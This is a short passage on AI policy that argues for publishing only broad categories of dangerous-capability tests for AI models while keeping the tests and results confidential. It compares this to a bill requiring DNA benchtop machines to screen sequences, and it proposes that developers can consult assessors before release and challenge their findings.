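The usual compromise is to publish the broad categories and keep the tests and results confidential. The Biotech bill already takes this approach to DNA. It requires benchtop machines to screen for dangerous sequences, but forbids manufacturers to store the database on the machine in a form that users could extract. Officials could similarly show a model's test results only to its developer. A general phrase such as "helps to design a pathogen" gives an attacker very little information, whereas a public ranking of models by that ability would show which ones to seek out. Confidential tests make it harder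 for a developer to predict the result and for outsiders to spot a mistake, so a developer would need a way to consult the assessors before release and to challenge their findings afterwards.
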